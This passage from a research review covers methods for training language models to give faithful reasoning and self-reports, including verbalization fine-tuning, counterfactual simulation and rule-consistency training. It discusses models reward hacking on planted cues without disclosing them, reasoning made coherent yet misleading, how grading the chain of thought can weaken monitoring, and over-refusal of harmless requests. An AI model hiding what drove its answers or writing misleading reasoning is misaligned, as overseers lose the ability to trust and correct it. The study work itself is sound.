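| Correct, reasoning agrees | 45 | 54 | 63 | 74 |
| Correct, reasoning disagrees | 13 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Wrong, reasoning agrees | 24 | 40 | 21 | 23 |
| Wrong, reasoning disagrees | 17 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

On law questions, the largest increase was in wrong answers that agreed with their reasoning. This makes agreement a weaker sign that an answer is right. After ordinary training, 65% of the answers that agreed with their reasoning were correct, compared with 58% after CLARITY. A lawyer who discarded every response whose answer contradicted its reasoning would keep many more answers with CLARITY, but a larger share of them would be wrong.

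With CLARITY, the reasoning probably changed to fit many of the answers. After ordinary training, 285 of the 2,114 law answers were correct but disagreed with their reasoning. If CLARITY had only changed answers to match the reasoning, those 285 would have become wrong, but the CLARITY model had only 44 fewer correct answers. This evidence is indirect because it compares two separately trained models, and the recombined questions could also have affected the results.

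Both checkers test only coherence, which a reader could in principle judge without knowing anything about the model. The loan model's misleading reasoning would therefore have earned the full consistency reward.

### Listeners that finish the reasoning

Other models can also test whether reasoning is usable. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model called the speaker writes its reasoning and an answer. A program makes three shortened versions of the reasoning, keeping the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines, and gives each version to three listener models. Each listener continues the reasoning to its own answer without seeing the speaker's. The speaker earns a point for each listener answer that matches its own, up to nine, whether or not its answer is correct.

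The researchers trained two speaker models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 reasoning problems and tested them on four other benchmarks. In one test, they added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning. As in many of the earlier experiments, the model had to report which cue influenced its answer.

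Rewarding matches alone made the models acknowledge the hint more often, by an average of 4.1 percentage points for Qwen3 and 3.7 for Phi-4, but lowered their accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers added points for correct answers to the same reward, both models became less accurate on average and acknowledged hints less often than before training. During training, the score for matches rose slowly while the score for correctness stagnated. The formula as written gives up to nine points for matches and only three for a correct answer, so a different balance might have worked better.

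Training the two aims separately worked. The researchers first rewarded matches with GRPO, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach correct answers, masking the reasoning so that the models trained only on the answer tokens. The gains were modest. Both models acknowledged hints 2.5 points more often than before training, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points for Qwen3 and 1.5 for Phi-4. When a hint changed Qwen3's answer, its reasoning still left this out about a third of the time. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for words from a list, which is a crude check.

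The researchers also ran two tests of how much Qwen3's answers depended on its reasoning. In one, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer. In the other, they inserted mistakes and let it continue. In both tests, the answers became slightly more dependent on the reasoning, by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, when the researchers rewarded Qwen3 directly for acknowledging hints, it did so 12.6 points more often, but its answers depended less on its reasoning and its accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Training a model to report one kind of cue may therefore not make the rest of its reasoning more faithful.

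The researchers call reasoning faithful if a similarly capable listener can follow it to the same answer. This definition is closer to causal than to explanatory faithfulness, but reasoning can meet it without showing what caused the original answer. The loan model's reasoning usually led to the same recommendation whichever nationality the prompt gave, so listeners might well have reached that recommendation too.

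Cutting the reasoning early makes the test harder for such a model. A listener that saw only the applicant's details would judge his finances for itself and might approve him. The speaker could then earn more by citing nationality at the start or by calling his finances worrying in the first line, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

Listeners can also match the speaker's answer by solving an easy question themselves. A speaker can therefore improve its score by giving the answer most models would give, which changes its behaviour without making its reasoning more truthful. Using different models as listeners doesn't solve this, but it did make the speaker more likely to acknowledge hints. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker instead, most of that gain disappeared, while accuracy stayed about the same.

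### Whether to reward the chain of thought

All three methods reward the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI tries to avoid. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), the company calls this one of the clearest risks to its ability to monitor models, because models may learn to write misleading reasoning. OpenAI had discovered that some of its training runs accidentally exposed the chain of thought to automated graders. It found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, but it kept its policy of avoiding such rewards.

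In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had also graded chains of thought by accident. These incidents give only limited reassurance about a consistency reward, which would put pressure on the reasoning deliberately and throughout training.

Leaving the chain of thought unrewarded also has a drawback. In experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, models rewarded only for their answers and format often wrote reasoning that contradicted those answers, which could badly mislead a user who relies on it. For an auditor, though, a contradiction is a useful warning that something other than the written reasoning may have produced the answer. Rewarding coherence removes that warning even if the cause remains.

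A developer can instead leave the chain of thought unrewarded and reward only a report that the model writes after its answer. *Confessions*, separate accounts of whether the model followed its instructions, are trained this way. The developer can then still use the chain of thought as evidence to check the report.

Models seem to control a later report more easily than their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models followed such instructions less than 10% of the time in their chain of thought, but between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time in their final output. This makes the chain of thought valuable as independent evidence, and it suggests that a later report is easier to train, whether to be accurate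 or misleading.

The study tested whether models could control their reasoning on request. It doesn't show that the reasoning would stay the same under a reward applied over thousands of training examples, and the experiments with CLARITY and CORA suggest that it wouldn't.

Rewarding only the report doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. If the developer applies the report's advantage to the whole output, the update also changes the reasoning tokens, even if the checker never reads them. A model can also earn the reward by making its reasoning fit a false report if the checker compares the two. The developer should mask the reasoning tokens in the loss and base the check on other evidence, such as how the answer changes when the question changes.

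The same parameters produce both the report and the reasoning, so some influence may remain even then. The developer would therefore need to keep testing whether the chain of thought reveals bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such tests during training and before deployment, in which a model counts as easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat.

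## Rewarding reports that predict answers to changed questions

Comparing the report with how the model answers when the question changes gives a stricter reward than those of CLARITY and CORA. Most such experiments add a cue to the question, such as a line stating that a professor favours one answer, and the model has to report whether the cue changed its answer.

### Teaching a model to acknowledge cues

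The loan model never cited nationality as a reason, so reinforcement learning had no such admission to strengthen. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tried to solve this problem with *verbalization fine-tuning*. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to acknowledge cues in its chain of thought before reinforcement learning began.

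They used exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and seven cues that each pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another was a black square beside it, and a third was fake metadata that leaked it. Only two of the seven cues appeared in the fine-tuning data.

The model answered each question with and without a cue. If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention this, the researchers took the reasoning from the version without the cue and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it so that it attributed the change to the cue and ended with the cue's answer. If the cue didn't change the answer, they used the cue-free reasoning unedited. They then trained the model on these texts with supervised fine-tuning.

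The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. When a question contained a cue, the model earned a point for the wrong answer the cue suggested, and otherwise it earned a point for the correct answer. The reward did not depend on the reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that learned to exploit this flaw, a form of *reward hacking*, would report doing so.

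Their main measure was the share of all responses that followed a cue without acknowledging it:

undisclosed cue use = (1 − acknowledgement rate) × cue influence rate.

The acknowledgement rate covers only the answers that the cue influenced. For comparison, the researchers trained one copy without prior fine-tuning and another after applying a debiasing method that teaches models to ignore cues. The table gives averages for the five cues absent from the fine-tuning data.

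| Preparation | Acknowledged, before RL | Acknowledged, after RL | Undisclosed use, before RL | Undisclosed use, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Debiasing | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Debiasing looked best before reinforcement learning because the debiased model rarely followed cues. But after training with the flawed reward, all three versions followed cues at least 99% of the time, and the debiased model's outputs almost never disclosed this.

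Acknowledgements rose from 43% to 94% even though training did not directly reward them. Turpin and colleagues suggest that exploiting cues openly is easier for a model that already discusses them. Responses that mention a hint towards C probably end in C more often, so they receive more reward, and the update reinforces the acknowledgement along with the answer.

The 94% is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because by the end of training cues influenced practically every answer, so a model could be right just by acknowledging every cue it saw. The researchers looked at earlier checkpoints and averaged how often the model acknowledged a cue that had influenced it and how often it stayed silent about one that had not. On this measure, where chance is 50%, the fine-tuned model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77%, then fell to 57% as it came to acknowledge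 cues almost every time.

The acknowledgements also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, most included both the cue's answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards, most mentioned only a hint towards some option. On questions without cues, the model sometimes reported a bias towards an option it had considered first. The researchers could not tell whether these reports were made up or described a real effect of the order.

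In another run, the researchers left three cues out of both stages of training. The models still learned to follow these cues about 70% of the time, but undisclosed use was 15% with verbalization fine-tuning and 63% without it. The fine-tuning therefore also taught models to acknowledge cues they had never trained on, although all seven cues were fairly similar. The researchers also warn that teaching a model to discuss exploits could help it find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

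### Counterfactual simulation training, step by step

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. Their method has five steps:

1. **Pair the questions.** In the cue experiments, the original question contains a cue and the changed one doesn't. In the generic experiments, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least". The researchers kept only generic questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator could not succeed just by solving the question itself.
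2. **Sample the reasoning.** The model reasons about and answers both questions. It answers the original once in the cue experiments and 16 times in the generic ones.
3. **Predict.** The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the answer to the changed question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, for comparison. Reasoning passes if the first prediction is correct.
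4. **Rewrite.** If no sample passes, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. When a cue has changed the answer, the instructions tell it to argue for the answer it gives without the cue, then state that it is switching because of the cue. When the cue has had no effect, the rewritten text has to state that instead.
5. **Train.** Reasoning that passes becomes a positive example and reasoning that fails becomes a negative one. The researchers then return to step 2, for up to six rounds.

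The training minimises a *contrastive loss*, which makes positive examples more probable and negative ones less so. Leaving out a small constant that prevents numerical errors, the loss for one question is

−R ln p⁺ − λR ln(1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the model gives to the positive and negative examples. The weight λ is 0.4, and R is 5 if the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse. Suppose p⁺ is 0.2 and p⁻ is 0.6. The loss is 5 × 1.61 + 2 × 0.92, or about 9.9. If training raises p⁺ to 0.6 and lowers p⁻ to 0.2, the loss falls to about 3.0.

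These probabilities are invented. A model gives any particular passage of reasoning a far smaller probability, so the second term of the loss, as written, would be close to zero. That may be why the researchers saw little difference when they varied λ between 0.1 and 1.

Both examples include the answer as well as the reasoning, so the training can change behaviour. Without the reasoning, the simulator rarely predicts that a cue has changed the answer, so the reasoning helps mostly when the model has followed a cue. Giving those examples five times the weight therefore encourages the model to follow cues as well as to report doing so. Hase and Potts chose a weight of five because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models. They also mixed in the model's own answers to the changed questions to keep those answers stable.

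### Results with cues

The researchers measured success with the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

A simulator that never predicts influence scores zero, no matter how rare influence is. One that detects half of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 98% of the others as uninfluenced scores 70%.

For gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets of logic, ethics and law questions. On MMLU it rose by about 35 points, though the paper's abstract calls this a gain in accuracy. Without the reasoning, the simulator did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers. On the logic questions, the simulator reportedly detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below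 3%. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of about 57 points, more than the paper reports for any dataset, so they may come from a different calculation.

Prompting helped much less than training. The most effective prompt told the model Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked and raised its G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. Telling gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer made little difference.

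The improvement extended to other subjects and to six cues that the researchers had kept out of training. After gpt-oss-20b was trained on MMLU, its G-mean on medical exam questions rose from 25% to 72%. Larger models gained more, though they did not start out better. On the new cues, Qwen3-4B rose from 35% to 61% and Qwen3-235B from 35% to 70%. A 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest. Task accuracy usually changed by only a point or two.

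Much of the efficiency came from rewriting. With it, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning with eight samples per question and no rewriting took more than ten hours, even with the simulator that suited it best. On new cues, rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting barely changed it.

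Hase and Potts also tried verbalization fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, and it raised the G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for their own method. The comparison may understate the value of verbalization fine-tuning, because in the earlier study most of the rise in acknowledgements came during the reinforcement learning that followed it.

In one physics question, gpt-oss-120b had to say how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt falsely marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model wrote that this option was correct and chose it. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and said that the comment seemed physically wrong, but still chose the marked answer because of the comment. The simulator could then predict that the model would answer correctly without the comment.

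The new reasoning is more useful, but it may not describe how the model reached the same answer before training. The rewriting instructions prescribe the order of its steps, in which the model first works out its own answer and then defers. The trained model may now actually follow this order, since it writes the steps before it answers. Its account would then be faithful, but partly because training had changed how it reaches its answer.

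### Where the gains stop

The method largely failed with cues that argue *against* an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, almost as often as ordinary cues did (22%). The researchers trained the model on four such cues and tested it on the same four with new questions. Its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, whereas with ordinary cues it rose from 34% to 72%. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, so it had apparently memorised them without learning to recognise this kind of influence. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is language models' difficulty with negation.

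Simulator accuracy on generic questions also rose only slightly, by about 2 points, and not all of that gain came from better reasoning. On the logic questions, seeing the model's reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On one of the two ethics datasets, this benefit rose from 1.5 to 3 points. On the other ethics dataset and the law questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict without any reasoning. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

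In one generic pair, the model had to decide whether "a man with a backpack looks upon white objects on the ground" implies that he is hiking. Before training, it answered no because he might be on a street. The changed question put him on a mountain trail, and the simulator wrongly predicted that the answer would become yes. After training, the model wrote that he might just be standing there, which also applies on a trail, and the simulator predicted the answer correctly. The second reason predicts the model's answers better, though one example can't show that it is the real reason.

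A further experiment may explain why generic questions are harder. The researchers moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so gpt-oss-20b had to explain in advance how a cue it had not seen would affect it. It could only guess which cue was coming, and might discuss a comment in the prompt when the changed question cited a professor. A model can't usefully report a dependence if it doesn't know which one the test will examine.

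Hase and Potts trained separate models on cues and on generic questions, and found no transfer between the two. For example, training a model to admit that it deferred to a professor did not make its reasoning more predictive in general.

### Training only the explanation

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward an explanation that the model writes after its answer. They also use the masking described earlier to restrict the update to the explanation's tokens.

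They changed the question in two ways. The first was to insert a single word. Suppose Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, the word was influential. The second was to add an opinion to the prompt, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", which always favoured a wrong answer.

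With influence I and mention M defined as before, the reward is 1 if I = M and 0 otherwise. The model gets the reward by mentioning an influential word or leaving out an irrelevant one. The inserted word was influential in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get an average reward of 0.5. A program detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word.

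The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about everyday inferences and social situations, with separate models for each kind of change. The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The last column shows results on datasets the models had not trained on.

| Change | Model | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
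|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Inserted word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The figures for opinions support the paper's claim of consistent generalization to new datasets, but the figures for inserted words do not, since almost none of the improvement carried over.

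Transfer between the two kinds of change was also weak. Llama models trained on opinions scored 0.18 on inserted words, up from 0.05, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. Training on inserted words left both models below 0.1 on opinions. The paper's text attributes the 0.18 to training on inserted words and testing on opinions, the reverse of what its table shows. It then argues that Llama must have learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure, because arbitrary words offer no fixed phrase to memorise. If the table is right, there is no evidence for that argument.

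### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The paper's text gives these models scores of 0.664 and 0.607 on opinions, the same scores its tables give for reinforcement learning. A separate detection table gives Qwen3-8B about 0.55 on inserted words and 0.59 on opinions. The text and that table are inconsistent about Llama, so its detection scores are unclear.

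Models that had learned to detect influences still did not disclose them when asked to explain their decisions. They often gave generic reasons or claimed that the inserted word had no effect. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will mention an influence unprompted just because it can answer a direct question about it. However, training the explanations modestly improved the yes-or-no answers.

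A model might be good at detection without privileged access, by learning that the word "secretly" usually matters in questions about motives and "smilingly" usually doesn't.

### Labels from an earlier model

Cheah and colleagues measured influence once, before training, and kept using those labels. This saves a lot of computation, but the labels can become outdated as training changes the model.

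Suppose the word "secretly" changed the original model's answer but no longer changes the trained model's. An explanation that leaves the word out is now right, but the reward counts it as wrong. If the trained model mentions the word, it earns a point even though it is describing how the original model behaved.

The effect on the scores could be large. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are labelled influential, and a trained model mentions the inserted word in exactly those 50. Against the old labels, φ is 1. If training has changed whether the word influences the answer in 20 questions, 10 from each half, then φ against current behaviour is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 = 0.6.

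The paper is inconsistent about whether the evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions or the original model's. If it uses the trained model's, some of the improvement could come from those decisions drifting towards the old labels. If it uses the original model's, the scores don't show whether the explanations describe the trained model at all. Updating only the explanation probably limits drift, but the researchers did not measure the drift. They propose measuring influence again at every step. Hase and Potts do something similar by sampling new answers before each round.

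### One hint, five reports

The three methods accept different reports. Suppose a question asks for 147 + 255 and offers only 392 and 402 as answers, and the prompt adds a hint that a teacher thinks the answer is 392. The model chooses 392 with the hint and 402 without it. Verbalization fine-tuning doesn't reward reports, so its column shows whether its judge would count the report as an acknowledgement. The simulator's predictions are only likely.

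| Report | Verbalization judge | Simulator predicts 402 | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would have said 402, but I followed the teacher." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I added in columns and got 392." | No | No | No |
| "I added in columns and got 392, as the teacher did." | No | No | Yes |
| "The teacher's view did not affect my answer." | No | No | Yes |
| "I added in columns and got 402, then followed the teacher." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

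The word search accepts a flat denial because it checks only whether the explanation mentions the teacher. Similarly, in training, Qwen3-8B argued for an answer at length without referring to a colleague's opinion in the prompt, then added that the colleague's answer was correct. This explanation earned the full reward without stating that the opinion had changed the answer. The judge that Turpin and colleagues used would have rejected it, because its instructions exclude reports that only mention agreement after an independent argument.

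If the model would have chosen 392 anyway, the first report is false. The simulator would wrongly predict 402, and Cheah and colleagues would give no reward because the report mentions a hint that had no influence. Verbalization fine-tuning would supply an example that doesn't mention the hint. All three methods therefore discourage false reports of a hint's influence, at least while some hints in training have no effect.

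### From a cue to a procedure

The last report in the table passes every check even if the model never added in columns. The model might have looked one column ahead, recalled the sum, or copied the teacher's answer without calculating anything. Removing the hint tests only the second half of the report.

A report about a cue is easy to test, because a researcher can delete the cue and see whether the answer changes. A report such as "I added in columns" is harder to test, because the researcher has to find questions on which column addition and other methods lead to different answers.

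Even then, rewarding one prediction at a time may not favour truthful reports. A model might look one column ahead and guess the carry, and so answer 147 + 255 with 402 half the time and 302 the other half. If it reports this truthfully, the simulator has to guess between the two answers and will be right half the time. If it falsely reports column addition, the simulator will predict 402 and also be right half the time, so both reports earn the same average reward.

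A checker could tell the strategies apart by comparing the model's errors over many sums with the errors each strategy would produce. None of the three studies trained models to report procedures. Their gains barely carried over from opinions to inserted words, or from cues to generic questions, so learning to report cues probably won't teach a model to report how it adds.

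## Rewarding stated rules that match behaviour across many prompts

A model can also report a rule for a class of questions, such as "when I add three-digit numbers, I look one column ahead". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes reports about a model's general properties from explanations of what drove a specific behaviour. A single answer is weak evidence about a rule, but a checker can test the rule on any number of new questions.

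### Two separate conversations

In a single conversation, a model could infer the rule from its own answer, or follow the rule only because it had just stated it. *Self-CTRL*, a training method from MIT, avoids both problems by getting the rule and the behaviour in separate conversations, so both have to come from what the model has learned.

The model may have learned only a general idea of how AI assistants behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own behaviour from a short description of a situation, and their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. When they were asked the same question about AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.16. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

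*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) measured the gap between stated rules and behaviour in four models, without any consistency training. Each model stated its policy on 45 kinds of harmful request, then received such requests in fresh conversations. Llama 3.3 70B stated that it would always refuse in 36 of the 45 categories, but its behaviour matched its rules only about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini matched its rules 80% of the time, but gave no testable rule for 13 categories. The low scores may be partly an artefact of the scoring method, in which a program counted a substantial reply as compliance unless it contained one of 48 refusal phrases.

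Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary training cannot close this gap. It scores each output separately, so it never penalises a model for stating a rule in one conversation and breaking it in another.

### The objective

Let y be the model's answer to a question x, and let e be the rule it states when asked a question q about how it handles such cases. The consistency function φ(e, y) is higher the better the rule predicts the answer. (It is unrelated to the correlation φ in Phi-CCT.) *Self-CTRL* minimises the loss

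L = −E[φ(e, y)],

where E is the average over rules and answers that the model produces independently. The gradient, which determines how the parameters change, is

∇L = −E[(∇log p(y | x) + ∇log p(e | q)) × φ(e, y)].

The first term in the inner brackets changes behaviour, by making answers that fit the rule more likely. The second changes explanations, by making rules that fit the answer more likely. A weight λ sets the balance:

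L = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss.

With λ = 1 only the answers receive the consistency reward, and with λ = 0 only the rules do.

Suppose a model says 80% of the time that it refuses a certain kind of request, and otherwise says that it complies. It actually refuses 30% of the time. The stated rule and the behaviour then agree in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of pairs. Explanation training would push the model towards always saying that it complies, which would raise agreement to 70%. Behaviour training would push it towards always refusing, which would raise agreement to 80%. The consistency function doesn't determine which outcome is better, so the developer has to choose.

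### Scoring a stated bias

In the first experiment, the model imitated biased coins and reported each coin's probability of heads, p. If it produced h heads and t tails, the report earned the average log-likelihood per flip:

φ = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t).

Suppose the model produces seven heads in ten flips, and its stated bias is scored by the average log-likelihood per flip. A stated bias of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. A stated bias of 0.7 scores higher, at (7 × −0.357 + 3 × −1.204) / 10 = −0.611. Exaggerating the bias to 0.9 lowers the score to −0.765.

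A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten flips about 17% of the time, so a wrong report can score higher than the correct one in a single short run. Over many runs, though, reporting the true probability gets the highest average score.

This kind of reward could also solve the problem with 147 + 255, where a truthful report of guessing the carry and a false report of column addition earned the same reward. The truthful report implies a probability of 0.5 for each of 402 and 302, so it scores −0.69 every time. If column addition would produce 302 only 2% of the time, the false report scores −0.02 when the answer is 402 and −3.91 when it is 302, which averages −1.97 when the two answers are equally frequent. Using this reward would require working out which probabilities each strategy implies, and the researchers did not try this with arithmetic.

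### One hundred coins

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) had already trained models on biased coins and asked them questions such as which of four coins to use to get heads. According to *Self-CTRL*, models could draw qualitative conclusions in such experiments but struggled to state the exact bias.

The MIT researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, with biases between 0.1 and 0.9. As with planted preference weights, common sense could not reveal the biases. They divided the coins into three groups:

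- **Fully supervised (50 coins).** The model also trained on short Python functions that stated the correct bias.
- **Experimental (40 coins).** The model first trained only on flips. In the consistency training that followed, it wrote ten candidate functions at a time, and each earned a reward for how well it predicted flips the model had generated separately.
- **Held-out (10 coins).** The model trained only on flips, and consistency training never used these coins.

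Only the explanations earned the consistency reward. A penalty discouraged the model from changing how it generated flips.

The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than giving the average bias for every coin. Unlike a correlation, it penalises reports that rank the coins correctly but get the numbers wrong. If three coins have biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the model reports 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is 1 but R² is only 0.56.

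On the experimental coins, R² between the stated bias and the bias of the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the held-out coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The researchers also trained another model directly on the correct biases of all 90 other coins, and it scored 0.62 on the held-out ones. This model did slightly better than the first at stating the true biases, with an R² of 0.69 compared with 0.63.

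Consistency training therefore generalised about as well as training on the correct answers, though ten coins and one training run are too few to show that the two are equal. Before consistency training, the model had learned the experimental and held-out coins in the same way, yet R² was −0.23 for the experimental coins and 0.24 for the held-out ones. That difference shows how much R² depends on which coins are in the group. The reports were also still imprecise, since an R² of 0.64 means a typical error of about 0.15 for ten coins spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9.

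A stated bias describes how often the model writes "heads", not how it decides what to write next. Because the reward depends only on the number of heads and tails, a model that repeated a fixed pattern would get the same reward as one whose flips were independent.

### Rules for handling requests

The second experiment used rules in ordinary language about which requests the model would refuse. The researchers took requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow stated principles, and grouped them into ten categories, such as privacy and discrimination. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 756 requests from eight of these categories. For each category, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would and would not generate, and under what conditions.

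A program can't calculate the likelihood of a response from such a rule, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the model. Four had instructions based on ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and four had instructions opposing those theories. Each juror judged whether the response complied with the rule, and φ was the average probability they gave to "yes". The researchers hoped that a vague rule would divide jurors with different values, while a precise one would not. For behaviour training, they added a reward for engaging with requests, because a model could otherwise be perfectly consistent by saying it refuses everything and then doing so.

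In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. In another, Gemini used the rule to write new requests that the model should refuse or fulfil, and the researchers checked whether the model did so. They also measured how often the model fulfilled harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and how often it refused harmless ones from real conversations.

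| Training | Simulatability gain | Correct refusals predicted from the rule | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% | 1% or 3% |
| Explanations (λ = 0) | 0.81 | 92% | Below 15% | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

The paper gives two different figures for refusals of harmless requests before training. According to its abstract, behaviour training did not substantially increase these refusals, but refusing one harmless request in ten would be a serious nuisance in a product.

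The rise from 36% to 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because the test requests depend on the rule being tested. For example, after explanation training, the privacy rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, and Gemini tested it by asking how to obtain someone's Social Security number, which most chat models would refuse to answer anyway. The simulatability test is a better comparison because every version of the model received the same 400 requests.

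Even there, the rules may have helped mainly because Gemini learned from them that the model complied with most borderline requests. A comparison with giving Gemini only the model's refusal rate would show how much more the rules helped.

One example shows how explanation training can improve consistency without producing a useful rule. A user asked the model to review university applications and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model stated a rule against discriminatory content but offered to help, and the jury scored it 0. After behaviour training, the model refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. The jury scored this 1, although it was instructed to reject rules irrelevant to the request.

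The jury judges whether a response satisfies the rule, not whether the rule predicts the response. For example, almost any reply to a question about admissions satisfies a rule against explosives. The researchers consider this the biggest limitation of their design. They tried asking jurors for predictions instead, but the scores varied too little to be useful in training.

### Why safer behaviour made the rules look worse

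Behaviour training made the model refuse more harmful requests, but its simulatability gain fell from −0.09 to −0.29, mostly because predictions made without the rule improved from 73.0% to 78.5% correct. The reported gains imply that accuracy with the rule barely changed, from about 71% to 72%. After explanation training, accuracy with the rule was about 95%.

The researchers suggest that the untrained rules were too vague to push behaviour in any specific direction, so the model moved towards what people expect of a cautious assistant. Gemini could predict that behaviour without reading a rule. They also think the model may have followed its rules on training requests but not on new ones.

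Pres and colleagues suggested that better-aligned models would be easier to explain. The behaviour-trained model was easier to predict, but the rules it stated still misled Gemini more often than they helped.

Behaviour training also depends on the stated rule being a good one, because a model that stated a harmful rule would earn a reward for following it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven related methods on 108 models that had learned to misbehave and found that the effects varied significantly. Those methods train a model to give similar outputs to related prompts, so the results may not apply directly to training on stated rules.

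### Keeping the rules up to date

Reports can become outdated as training changes the model. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned models on their own records, and the models then partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning. *Self-CTRL* reduces this problem by comparing each new rule with a fresh response from the current model.

Fresh comparisons help only if the checker is accurate enough. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to questions that included hints, and varied how often the training labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations tracked the current model better than the original one. At 60% or less, they matched neither. The threshold may differ for other tasks, but the result suggests that a noisy jury could prevent a model from learning accurate rules.

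### A model that rarely refused

The researchers repeated the request experiment with Qwen3-8B. Consistency again reached about 0.8, but explanation training improved simulatability only slightly. Qwen complied with most of the training requests from the start, and the jurors almost always agreed, which left little to learn from.

Suppose a model fulfils all 100 requests in its training data. The rules "I refuse only instructions for making explosives" and "I refuse anything illegal" might both fit every response, even though they predict different behaviour on a request about shoplifting. As with the two explanations of the loan decisions, only cases where the rules' predictions differ can distinguish between them.

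In the test where Gemini wrote new requests, Qwen almost always complied when its stated rule implied compliance, but often failed to refuse when the rule implied refusal. Behaviour training and mixed training made Qwen safer on HarmBench, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The researchers recommend adding requests close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, but have not tested this.

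### Strategies that are hard to put into words

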